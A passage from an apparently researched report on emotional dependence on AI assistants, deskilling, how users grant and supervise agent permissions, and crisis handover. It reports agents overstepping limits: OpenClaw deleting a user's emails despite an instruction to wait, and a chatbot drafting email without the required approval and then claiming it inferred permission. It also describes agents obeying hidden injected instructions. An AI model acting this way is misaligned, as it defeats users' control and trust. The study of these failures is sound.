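The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to spend, and lonely people may talk for longer. The randomly assigned conditions had more mixed effects. For the same amount of time, people who used voice were less dependent than those who typed. People assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but also less dependent, so confiding in a chatbot does not necessarily make people depend on it. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence.

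Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so either change could be due to the season or the holidays.

Averages may also hide the people most at risk. In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated checks on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Most users were neutral or task-focused, but a small group accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations.

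#### Wanting it more and liking it less

How the assistant behaves also matters. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the least relationship-seeking were formal and distant.

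At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Their sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. Overall, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics.

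The pattern comes from participants' ratings, not a diagnosis, and nobody tested whether these people could cope without the AI. But participants gained little to offset the risk. The warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

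Letting the model use earlier chats made little difference to attachment, which is surprising given the alleged role of ChatGPT's memory in Scott Winters's case. Four weeks of short chats may not be enough to show an effect, or memory may affect how believable advice is more than how attached people get.

#### Paying people to stop

The most direct test so far is an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). The participants were 625 Americans who had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, 84.4% of them mostly for productivity. They agreed to stop using AI in exchange for $40 a week, and were randomly assigned to stop for either one day or two weeks. The researchers found that giving up AI made people less lonely and more sociable.

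The experiment is good evidence that everyday use of an assistant can displace human contact, even when people use it mainly for work. It isn't evidence of dependence, because the average participant did better socially without AI, and a dependent person would do worse. The most dependent users are the least likely to give up AI for $40 a week, so the experiment probably missed them.

In the longest study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to use it more for companionship and confide in it more. This continued use was associated with lower wellbeing, mostly because heavier users spent less time with other people.

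The associations were small. The same follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing, so people who were already unhappy may have withdrawn from others and then turned to the chatbot. Findings about people who use Character.AI for company are also weak evidence about people who ask a general assistant about a rash.

### When the assistant is taken away

Dependence is easiest to see when a company withdraws a model that people are used to. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users protested under the hashtag #keep4o and described the new model as cold, and that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

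Many of the protesters were grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today". Another had named their companion Rui and felt that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". These users still had GPT-5 to answer their questions, and it would have met most of their needs if they had only been in the habit of asking or had lost the skill to decide for themselves. They missed a particular character, which points to attachment.

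People can grieve over an AI companion and still cope. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year. After an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, and then stopped using it. All these accounts come from people who chose to post, so they show that some users get very attached but not how many.

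Attachment also makes an unsafe model harder to retire. OpenAI had to correct GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, but some users fought to keep the model. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models and Its Impact* (2025) studied reactions in the first 48 hours after the model was replaced and found large differences between Japanese and English speakers. It recommends announcing such replacements in advance, introducing them gradually and keeping both models available for a short time. That would be kinder to attached users, but it would also expose people to the old model's faults for longer.

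Habit is more evident at work. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models, which revealed gaps in how they worked. None of these studies examined how people handled a health problem or a threat while their assistant was unavailable, the situation that matters most for personal safety.

### Skills without the assistant

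Evidence on lost skill comes from education and medicine. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave some participants an assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning and tested everyone on three more problems.

| Experiment | Correct after losing the AI | Correct, never had the AI | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped, never had the AI |
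|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result probably overstates the harm, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve a few problems early on, and the AI helped weak participants solve those problems. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

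How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers got 65% right when they later worked on their own. Those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as people who never had it. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been more motivated to begin with.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up sooner: an assistant that answers in seconds makes unaided work feel slow, and people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. If they are right, people could lose confidence before they lose any skill. However, the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect may not have lasted. Participants also earned nothing extra for a right answer, whereas someone deciding whether to go to hospital has a strong reason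 to get it right.

A longer trial in schools found a similar pattern. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. The students did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse in an unaided exam. These students failed to learn something new, which is different from losing a skill they already had.

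#### Two studies of colonoscopy

Experienced doctors have more skill to lose if they come to depend on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only two three-month periods, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

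A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Some of them did only a few procedures in the last phase, and after the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, the results before and after were almost the same.

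The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is too imprecise to rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may never have relied on it.

Spotting polyps is very different from deciding at home whether a chest pain can wait. Doctors can lose a skill they have practised over hundreds of colonoscopies, but most people face a possible heart attack only once or twice in their lives and have little skill to begin with. They are more likely to lose confidence, or the habit of asking someone nearby.

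### When deference makes sense

There is a good argument that people should defer to an assistant that judges better than they do, even if their own judgment gets worse as a result. Suppose that someone can tell unaided whether a symptom needs care 70% of the time, and the assistant gets it right 90% of the time. After years of asking it, the person alone is right only 50% of the time. If the assistant is available for a share *a* of their questions, they will be right in

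0.9*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*)

of cases. When the assistant is available 99% of the time, this comes to 89.6%, far better than the original 70%. They would be better off deferring as long as the assistant was available more than half the time. Keeping their old skill for the other 1% of questions would raise the total only from 89.6% to 89.8%.

These made-up numbers illustrate how dependence can be a sensible trade, as it is with glasses or a pacemaker. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowering that people with GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. They also stress that deference is often appropriate, for example when patients listen to doctors.

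The calculation assumes that the assistant is unavailable at random, but storms, power cuts and remote mountains are dangerous as well as bad for phone reception. It also leaves out the 10% of cases where the assistant is available but wrong. Someone who has kept their own judgment can catch some of these errors, as the physicians who used CORA did, but will also reject some good advice.

The argument also depends on people deciding better with the assistant than without it, and in the trial by Bean and colleagues they did not. Deference will become more reasonable if people do decide better with newer assistants.

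Deferring to an assistant is much harder to justify when the question is what the user wants. An assistant may know more than its user about the warning signs of a violent relationship, but it can't know better than she does whether she still loves her partner or what she is willing to give up. Users who ask it for permission to go out or spend money are not consulting an expert, because the assistant usually knows less about their situation than they do.

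Emotional reliance may also have benefits. Some earlier studies that Zhang and colleagues cite found that AI companions reduce loneliness and help people feel heard. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a survey in which attachment to a companion was associated with higher wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. The best evidence of a benefit comes from *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. After six weeks, users reported more positive mood than the control group, by about a third of a standard deviation. They used the app three or four days a week on average, so regular use of an AI system can help people. A general assistant not designed for this purpose may not have the same effect.

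The benefit also depends on what the assistant replaces. For the average user in the deactivation experiment, it seems to have replaced some time with other people. But someone with no friends nearby who can't afford a therapist may have nobody for the assistant to replace. Taking it away could harm them, even if a friend would be better.

### Attempts to discourage dependence

Assistants already encourage users to turn to other people. In the study by Fang and colleagues, the text version of ChatGPT reminded users of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested a social activity in about 15%. Nobody has shown that this reduces dependence. The voice versions did it less, yet their users were less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the assistant. The researchers didn't vary the reminders separately from the format, so the reminders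 may help a little while something else about text makes people more attached. Some of the most reliant Claude users avoided other sources of support even though Claude recommended them.

Several companies also let users choose a more professional, less friendly personality. The trial by Kirk and colleagues tested this indirectly, with encouraging results. People got less attached to the colder versions, found them just as helpful as the warm ones, and liked them more as the weeks went by. However, 15.8% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for the other versions. The researchers also assigned the personalities, and when users choose for themselves, those most at risk of attachment may be the least likely to pick a cold one.

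Standard training doesn't seem to stop assistants from taking over users' judgment. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score how helpful, honest and harmless answers are, using 360 artificial conversations that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgment. Picking the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Sharma and colleagues suggest scoring answers for their long-term effect on users and having assistants check in with users from time to time, but they tested neither idea.

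Developers have written little about these risks in their technical documents. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched documents that seven developers published between 2022 and 2025 for words related to various harms, and found that addiction and loss of skill got far less attention than hate speech or cyberattacks. They also found only ten papers on harms to thinking or mental health among roughly 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. A keyword search can miss measures that a company describes in other words or announces elsewhere. But they plausibly attribute the lack of attention to companies having no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

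The most promising design for protecting skills comes from schools. According to Liu and colleagues, Bastani's trial also included a version of GPT-4 that guided students through problems, and it partly prevented the harm to their exam results. That approach would be wrong for a man with chest pain, who needs to know at once whether to call an ambulance. An assistant could instead teach him the warning signs the next day, when he has time to learn, so that he needs it less if the pain returns.

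## How people give an AI agent authority to act, and how they supervise it

An AI agent's mistake can take effect before the user checks its work, so the user has to decide beforehand what the agent may do, or approve or stop its actions while it works.

An agent can often do far more than it has permission to do. Suppose the man with the tight chest connects an agent to his mailbox so that it can find a clinic's confirmation. The agent can probably also delete every message, because the mail service accepts its commands. Bucci and Lu warn in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, that a system without explicit controls acts to the limit of what it can do, regardless of what anyone has permitted. A human assistant with a key to the filing cabinet understands that the key is not permission to shred the files, but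 somebody has to build that distinction into software.

### From connecting an account to withdrawing permission

A grant of authority usually involves six steps:

1. *Connecting an account.* The man signs in to his mail service and agrees that the agent may use it. The service issues a *token*, a string of characters that works like a key, so the agent never needs his password. Most services do this through a standard called OAuth 2.0.
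2. *Setting limits.* He narrows what the agent may do with its access. He can write an instruction, choose from a menu such as "always", "ask" or "never", or set a fixed rule such as a spending cap.
3. *Choosing actions.* He asks for a clinic appointment, and the agent's model decides which messages to open, which website to use and what to type there. He sees few of these choices in advance.
4. *Approving actions.* Before some actions the software stops and asks him. In other cases a second AI model reviews the action in his place.
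5. *Keeping a record.* A log lists what the agent did. Bucci and Lu argue that it should also list which permission each action relied on, since otherwise he can see that the agent cancelled his meeting but not whether it was allowed to.
6. *Withdrawing permission.* He cancels the token or tightens the limits, and the agent's later requests fail.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found problems at several of these steps. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking, and a log showed that the software had marked the request as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the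 problem at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

A draft does little harm, and someone who asks for a draft has arguably agreed to one. But the user had chosen a setting under which the agent was supposed to ask them first, and they could switch off the hidden review only by blocking the tool altogether.

ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had the opposite problem. It asked for approval of every action that involved a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a remote browser, they could not set any permissions, and it opened Gmail freely. Codex, another OpenAI agent, had a clearly labelled switch for automatic review that was off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session at once.

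Access was hardest to withdraw in Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. Once a session had access to a folder, the user could not take it back. New sessions started without that access, but old ones stayed in the app's history and still had it when the user reopened them. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were to use the operating system's own controls, if available, or to uninstall the app. Companies change these products often, so some of this may be out of date.

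Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic research. Twelve reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 express the rules in a mathematically precise form, and 12 enforce them without leaving the decision to an AI model. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, though most of the commercial agents did. Much of the difficulty in designing these systems is that people may not know at the start what they will want to permit.

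### The OpenClaw case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it, "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to its host computer, where she ended all its processes.

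The accounts differ a little on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-written summary in a public incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that it attempted to delete them. The story is based on Yue's own posts, including a line Fortune (2026) quotes about watching OpenClaw "speedrun deleting your inbox".

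Yue says her instruction to wait was lost in *compaction* because her inbox was too large. An agent's model works from a limited amount of text, and when a long session fills that space, the software replaces earlier parts with a shorter version. Yue had also removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but was not sure she had found them all.

An instruction given in conversation is text that the model reads along with everything else. It works only if it is still in the model's context when the model chooses an action and the model gives it enough weight. An enforced limit works outside the model. For example, a mail service that has issued the agent a read-only token will reject a delete command, whatever led the agent to send it.

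Yue had asked only for suggestions, so a read-only connection would have been enough. With that connection, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it forgot her instruction. She could then have reviewed its list and given it temporary permission to move those messages to the trash.

Losing an instruction this way is not unusual. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files, mostly from users of coding agents. In 38 the model ignored an explicit instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out during compaction. In another 21, the model followed instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file or web page. The reports don't show how often agents go wrong, because people rarely post about a task that went well. Better models would solve only part of the problem these reports describe,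 since no model can follow an instruction it no longer has.

After the deletions, OpenClaw replied that it had saved the approval requirement in its memory as a hard rule. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model can still fail to follow it. A request to stop can fail in the same way if the agent has to read it and comply. Cancelling the agent's token at the mail service would be more reliable, provided the user can find the right page on a phone while the agent is still deleting messages.

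Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had grown overconfident because the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. She had good reason to trust it with that inbox, but her real inbox was larger, and the size turned out to matter in a way her tests had not covered.

### An experiment with three permission designs

Few people would think to check what happens during compaction, so it matters how well ordinary users can supervise an agent with the controls they are likely to get. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 US adults who don't work in software supervise a scripted agent through the same simulated day. The agent sorted their inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and finished their travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks and 7 were overreaches, meaning they went beyond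 what the user had asked for.

Participants used one of three designs:

- *Approving each action* (34 people): they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- *Automatic review* (44 people): an AI model had let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 overreaches.
- *Standing rules* (35 people): before the day began, they chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

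Standing rules gave the weakest protection against overreaches. People using them blocked 39.6% of overreaches, compared with 53.9% for people with automatic review and 59.6% for people who approved each action. After statistical adjustment, the share blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with approval of each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than with automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

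The table shows how often people said yes when the agent asked them about an overreach.

| Overreach | Approving each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
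| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

#### Why the rules did not help

The 35 participants set 140 rules, and 114 of them were "ask me first", which left the decision for later. Only 16 said "never" and 10 said "do it automatically". There were 245 overreaches in this group, seven for each person. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them, the automatic rules let 15 through, and the remaining 199 went to the user as a question. Users personally approved 133 of those, which accounted for most of the 148 overreaches that went through.

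"Ask me first" was often a sensible choice because the categories were broad. Spending money covered both the $35 airport ride that the user had requested and the $25 lounge pass that they hadn't. Automatic approval would have allowed both, and "never" would have left the user without a ride. Both actions in the private information category were overreaches, so "never" would have blocked nothing the user wanted. Still, 23 of the 35 chose to be asked, without knowing in advance what the agent would try to do that day.

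It is less clear why they then approved so many requests. If they had approved the 199 requests at the same 40% rate as the people who decided on every action, about 95 of the 245 overreaches (39%) would have gone through. The rules would then have made almost no difference, so the extra harm came from the approvals.

Selection may explain a little of the gap, because people who were strict about a category could choose "never", which left the more permissive people to answer the questions. But selection can't be the main reason. Even counting the overreaches that the rules blocked, 60% went through under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved each action.

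One guess is that people who had just set their own rules felt they had already taken precautions, and took each question as a sign that the system was working. People with automatic review had heard that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so they may also have taken a question as a mild warning. Yan did not ask participants for their reasons and draws no conclusion about what those reasons were.

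Some people approved things they had earlier ruled out. Before the task, participants had said whether they would want an assistant to do things like read their private messages unasked. They later approved 24 of the 56 requests for overreaches they had answered with "never". They may have had good reasons once they saw the details, but their earlier answer would have protected them only if they had turned it into a rule.

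Standing rules cut the number of questions from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they saved little time because setting them took time too. Participants who set rules spent an average of 129 seconds in total, compared with 142 for those who approved each action, and the difference could be due to chance. The saving should grow over months because people set the rules only once. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a design protects people.

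#### What a simulation cannot show

Participants in the study could not lose any money or messages, so their choices may differ from those they would make at home. They may be more cautious with their own bank records than with a fictional stranger's, or they may click "allow" carelessly after hundreds of permission requests. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to show how people's attention holds up over months.

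Yan also counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, whether or not the user would regret it. Nearly everyone allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which is the kind of initiative many people want. Excluding that call would lower every group's approval rate but would not change the order of the groups.

The designs differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing rules in itself makes people careless. Yan also assigned people at random at first, but later recruited extra participants only for the standing rules group. These late recruits did not create the gap between that group and the people who approved each action, because the gap was 25 points in the original random sample, though that sample had only 16 people with standing rules. Automatic review did fairly well partly because the reviewing model referred every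 overreach to the user. A reviewer that missed some would have let those actions run without the user seeing them.

### Too many questions, with too little in them

People who approve an agent's actions one by one soon get tired of it, which researchers call *approval fatigue*. Frequent prompts partly defeat their own purpose, because each harmless one makes people less likely to read the next. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, users of coding agents faced hundreds of prompts in a session, and some switched to "YOLO mode", which approves everything without asking. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 cases.

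In another 31 cases, the prompt did not include enough information, so reading it carefully would have helped the user little. For example, it might show a command to run a setup script without showing what the script would do.

An approval prompt can also describe an action fully without showing what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has no reason to refuse unless the prompt also shows where the file's contents came from.

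The researchers asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
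| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. With the best prompt, volunteers still let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they knew that judging requests was their whole task.

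Better prompts also take longer to answer. Someone who answers 18 a day spends about five minutes at 16.3 seconds each, and about ten minutes at 33.2 seconds. Most people would probably not keep that up for an assistant that is supposed to save them time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) therefore suggests letting routine actions run without interruption and demanding more of the user's attention when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. That is sensible, but something has to decide which actions are routine. If an AI model does it, users again rely on a reviewer they can't see.

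#### Undoing instead of approving

Some actions need no approval in advance because the user can reverse them later. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can see what each command did and undo its own mistakes. The system interrupts the user mainly when a program tries to access something sensitive, such as a file of passwords.

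Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual with fewer interruptions.

This uses a person's attention better than asking them a hundred questions about commands, but it works only for changes that the software can hold back. An agent cannot recall an email that the recipient has read, or undo the disclosure of a medical record to a company. Tomašev and colleagues would require explicit confirmation every time for such actions.

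Yan suggests a compromise for repeated decisions. If someone keeps approving messages to the same person, the system could propose a rule that allows messages to that person but still requires approval for new recipients. Such a rule would be narrow enough for people to commit to, unlike one about sending messages in general.

### Credentials that name the user, the agent and the limits

A permission system on the user's own device can't show a pharmacy or a bank what the agent is allowed to do, and they may not even know they are dealing with an agent. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards, using ordinary OAuth for agents tends to produce one of two bad results. Either the agent reuses the person's own token and passes for that person, or it gets a broad, long-lasting key. In both cases, it is then hard to establish who did what.

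South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding signed credentials to the existing standards. The agent would present three of them:

- a *user token*, which identifies the person;
- an *agent token*, which identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and known limits;
- a *delegation token*, which the person signs, and which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, until when, and how to check whether the person has revoked it.

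The service checks the signatures, the expiry date and the permitted actions before it acts. If a dispute follows, the tokens connect the action to a particular person, agent and set of limits.

An agent's known limits can matter as much as the user's wishes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to use the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment. But the agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat that nobody notices. If its credentials had specified that it could not process video, the portal could have requested a human review.

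The delegation token must have precise limits, but people prefer to write in ordinary language. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate the person's words into formal rules, which the person then checks. They recommend basing those rules on resources, such as a particular folder or account, because software can enforce "no access to this folder" far more reliably than "no sensitive data". The translation can still contain errors that the user misses, since someone who approves prompts without reading them may do the same with a page of rules.

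Agents also pass work to other agents. The usual principle is that each step may only narrow the permissions, so an agent allowed to spend $50 can't allow another to spend $100. Cryptography can enforce this, but *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that choosing the right initial permissions may still depend on a model, and that the permissions need to be maintained as the work changes.

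This approach also reduces privacy. In the version that South and colleagues describe most fully, an identity provider such as Google confirms the tokens, so it could learn which services a person's agent visits. A visit to a psychiatric clinic's booking page is revealing even if the provider never sees the appointment. South and colleagues also discuss other credentials that would disclose less but take more work to deploy.

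#### Duties around the credential

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that in high-stakes fields such as health care, an agent should get access only when a task needs it and lose it when the task ends, with human approval where appropriate. Before consenting, users would see what an agent can do and how much freedom it has. They could withdraw consent at any time.

The paper adds that withdrawal may be subject to the terms of the agreement or to exit penalties. A penalty may be reasonable when someone cancels a large piece of work halfway. It would be a bad idea for an agent that handles medicines, because it would discourage people from stopping the agent when it worries them.

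Tomašev and colleagues propose a *liability firebreak* for long chains of agents. At certain points, an agent must either accept full responsibility for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so a company or insurer would have to cover the liability, and the law would have to specify when. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting a person into the process merely to take the blame. Someone who pressed "allow" on an uninformative prompt is close to that position, since the log will record their approval.

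These designs exist only on paper, and no one has tested them with Yan's participants. They would make it easier to see who allowed what, but a service that checks a credential perfectly will still carry out a bad order that falls within the credential's limits.

### An agent that may reorder a medicine but not change the dose

Suppose the man with the tight chest now takes one 5 mg blood pressure tablet a day, and his pharmacy supplies 30 at a time. He tells his agent to reorder the tablets when they run low but not to change the dose. If his instruction exists only in the conversation, it is no stronger than Yue's instruction to wait, so he puts it in a signed permission for this agent at this pharmacy, valid for the next 180 days.

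| Limit | What can enforce it | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Only this prescription, in packs of 30 tablets of 5 mg | The pharmacy's system rejects any other order | Whether to accept a substitute when 5 mg tablets are out of stock |
| At least 25 days between orders, and at most six orders | The pharmacy's system counts them | Why he is running out early |
| At most $20 an order | The card company declines a larger payment | Whether to pay more if the price rises |
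| The permission ends after 180 days or when he cancels it | The pharmacy checks before each order | Whether he should still be taking the medicine |
| The agent may not change the dose he takes | Software can enforce this for orders only | Whether the agent's advice is leading him to take more or less |

With only a 25-day wait between orders, he could get 30 tablets every 25 days, or 1.2 a day, which would let him take a fifth more than his doctor prescribed. The limit of six orders prevents this by allowing only 180 tablets in 180 days. Without the limit, each order could be harmless by itself while together they added up to a higher dose, much as sending a file to an approved auditor completed a forbidden task in the example by Hossain and colleagues.

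Strict limits can also cause harm. If a rule allows the agent to order only 5 mg tablets and the pharmacy has only 2.5 mg tablets, the rule rejects the order, even though two of them contain the same dose. A pharmacist could resolve this in a minute, but the agent should not substitute one strength for another on its own because it could get the arithmetic wrong.

Bucci and Lu recommend that a system refuse to act whenever it can't confirm that it has permission, for example during an outage. Refusing is usually the safe choice for a payment, but it may not be for a medicine, since a missed tablet can be more dangerous than an unauthorised order, especially for a condition such as epilepsy. Ordering on day 25 leaves him five tablets, enough for five days, if the order fails, but this helps only if the agent tells him about the failure at once.

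Limits on what the agent can order cannot stop it from persuading him to change his dose. It could tell him that his readings look high and that two tablets would be reasonable, and he would take them himself. The parents of Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT planned her taper in conversation, which required no access to a pharmacy or a bank card. Permission systems control what an agent does through other software. They do not control its advice, although that advice may sound more authoritative if the agent also manages the supply.

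With access to his mail, the agent could also write to his doctor, report the high readings and ask for 10 mg tablets. The doctor might agree, and the new prescription would look valid. He can prevent this by not connecting his mail, or by insisting on approving every message to his doctor. Such messages would be rare, so approving them would not tire him.

Software also can't account for a decision that nobody has recorded. If his doctor tells him on the phone to stop the tablets because they make him dizzy, the permission remains valid and the next order will pass every check, unless somebody first cancels the permission or the prescription. Bucci and Lu note more generally that a valid delegation does not prove that an action is appropriate under current conditions.

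A question before each order would be worthwhile. It would come about once a month, too seldom to cause much fatigue, and could cover information the software doesn't have: "This is the same order as last time. Has your doctor changed anything, or have you been taking the tablets differently?" He might still press "yes" without reading it, as people did in Yan's study, but he would have a fair chance of catching a mistake.

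An agent that reorders a man's tablets may be the first to notice a change. If he cancels two orders in a row, he may have plenty left, have a new prescription from another pharmacy, or plan to stop taking them and have told nobody. He has authorized the agent to place orders, but that doesn't settle whether it should ask him about the cancellations, tell his wife or contact his doctor.

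## How assistants respond when a user is in danger

If the agent told the man's wife or doctor about the cancelled orders, that would be a *handover*, which means passing a user in danger to a human who can help. A full handover has six steps. The system notices the danger, chooses a reply, offers a helpline, has a human reviewer look at the case, alerts a relative or friend, and calls the emergency services. If it stops after the third step, the user still has to call the helpline.

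OpenAI designed the later steps in ChatGPT's response to danger mainly for suicide and self-harm. None of the alerts it describes covers a heart attack or secretly changing medication, so a man with a tight chest gets only advice in the chat, however worrying his answers become.

### Noticing danger in a single message

Many people in a psychiatric crisis don't describe it as one. Someone in a manic episode may ask for help with a grand business plan, and someone with paranoia may ask how to stop the neighbours from following them. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models recognise how urgent such cases are. They ran most of their tests in March and April 2026, on models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

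Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of a condition and a risk, such as depression with a risk to dependents. GPT-5.4 wrote four versions of each, from routine to emergency, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112 cases. Another model turned each case into a message from the patient or someone close to them, with every relevant fact included. Each chatbot read one message and chose one of four levels of urgency.

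| Correct level | Chatbots chose it | Chatbots chose a more urgent level |
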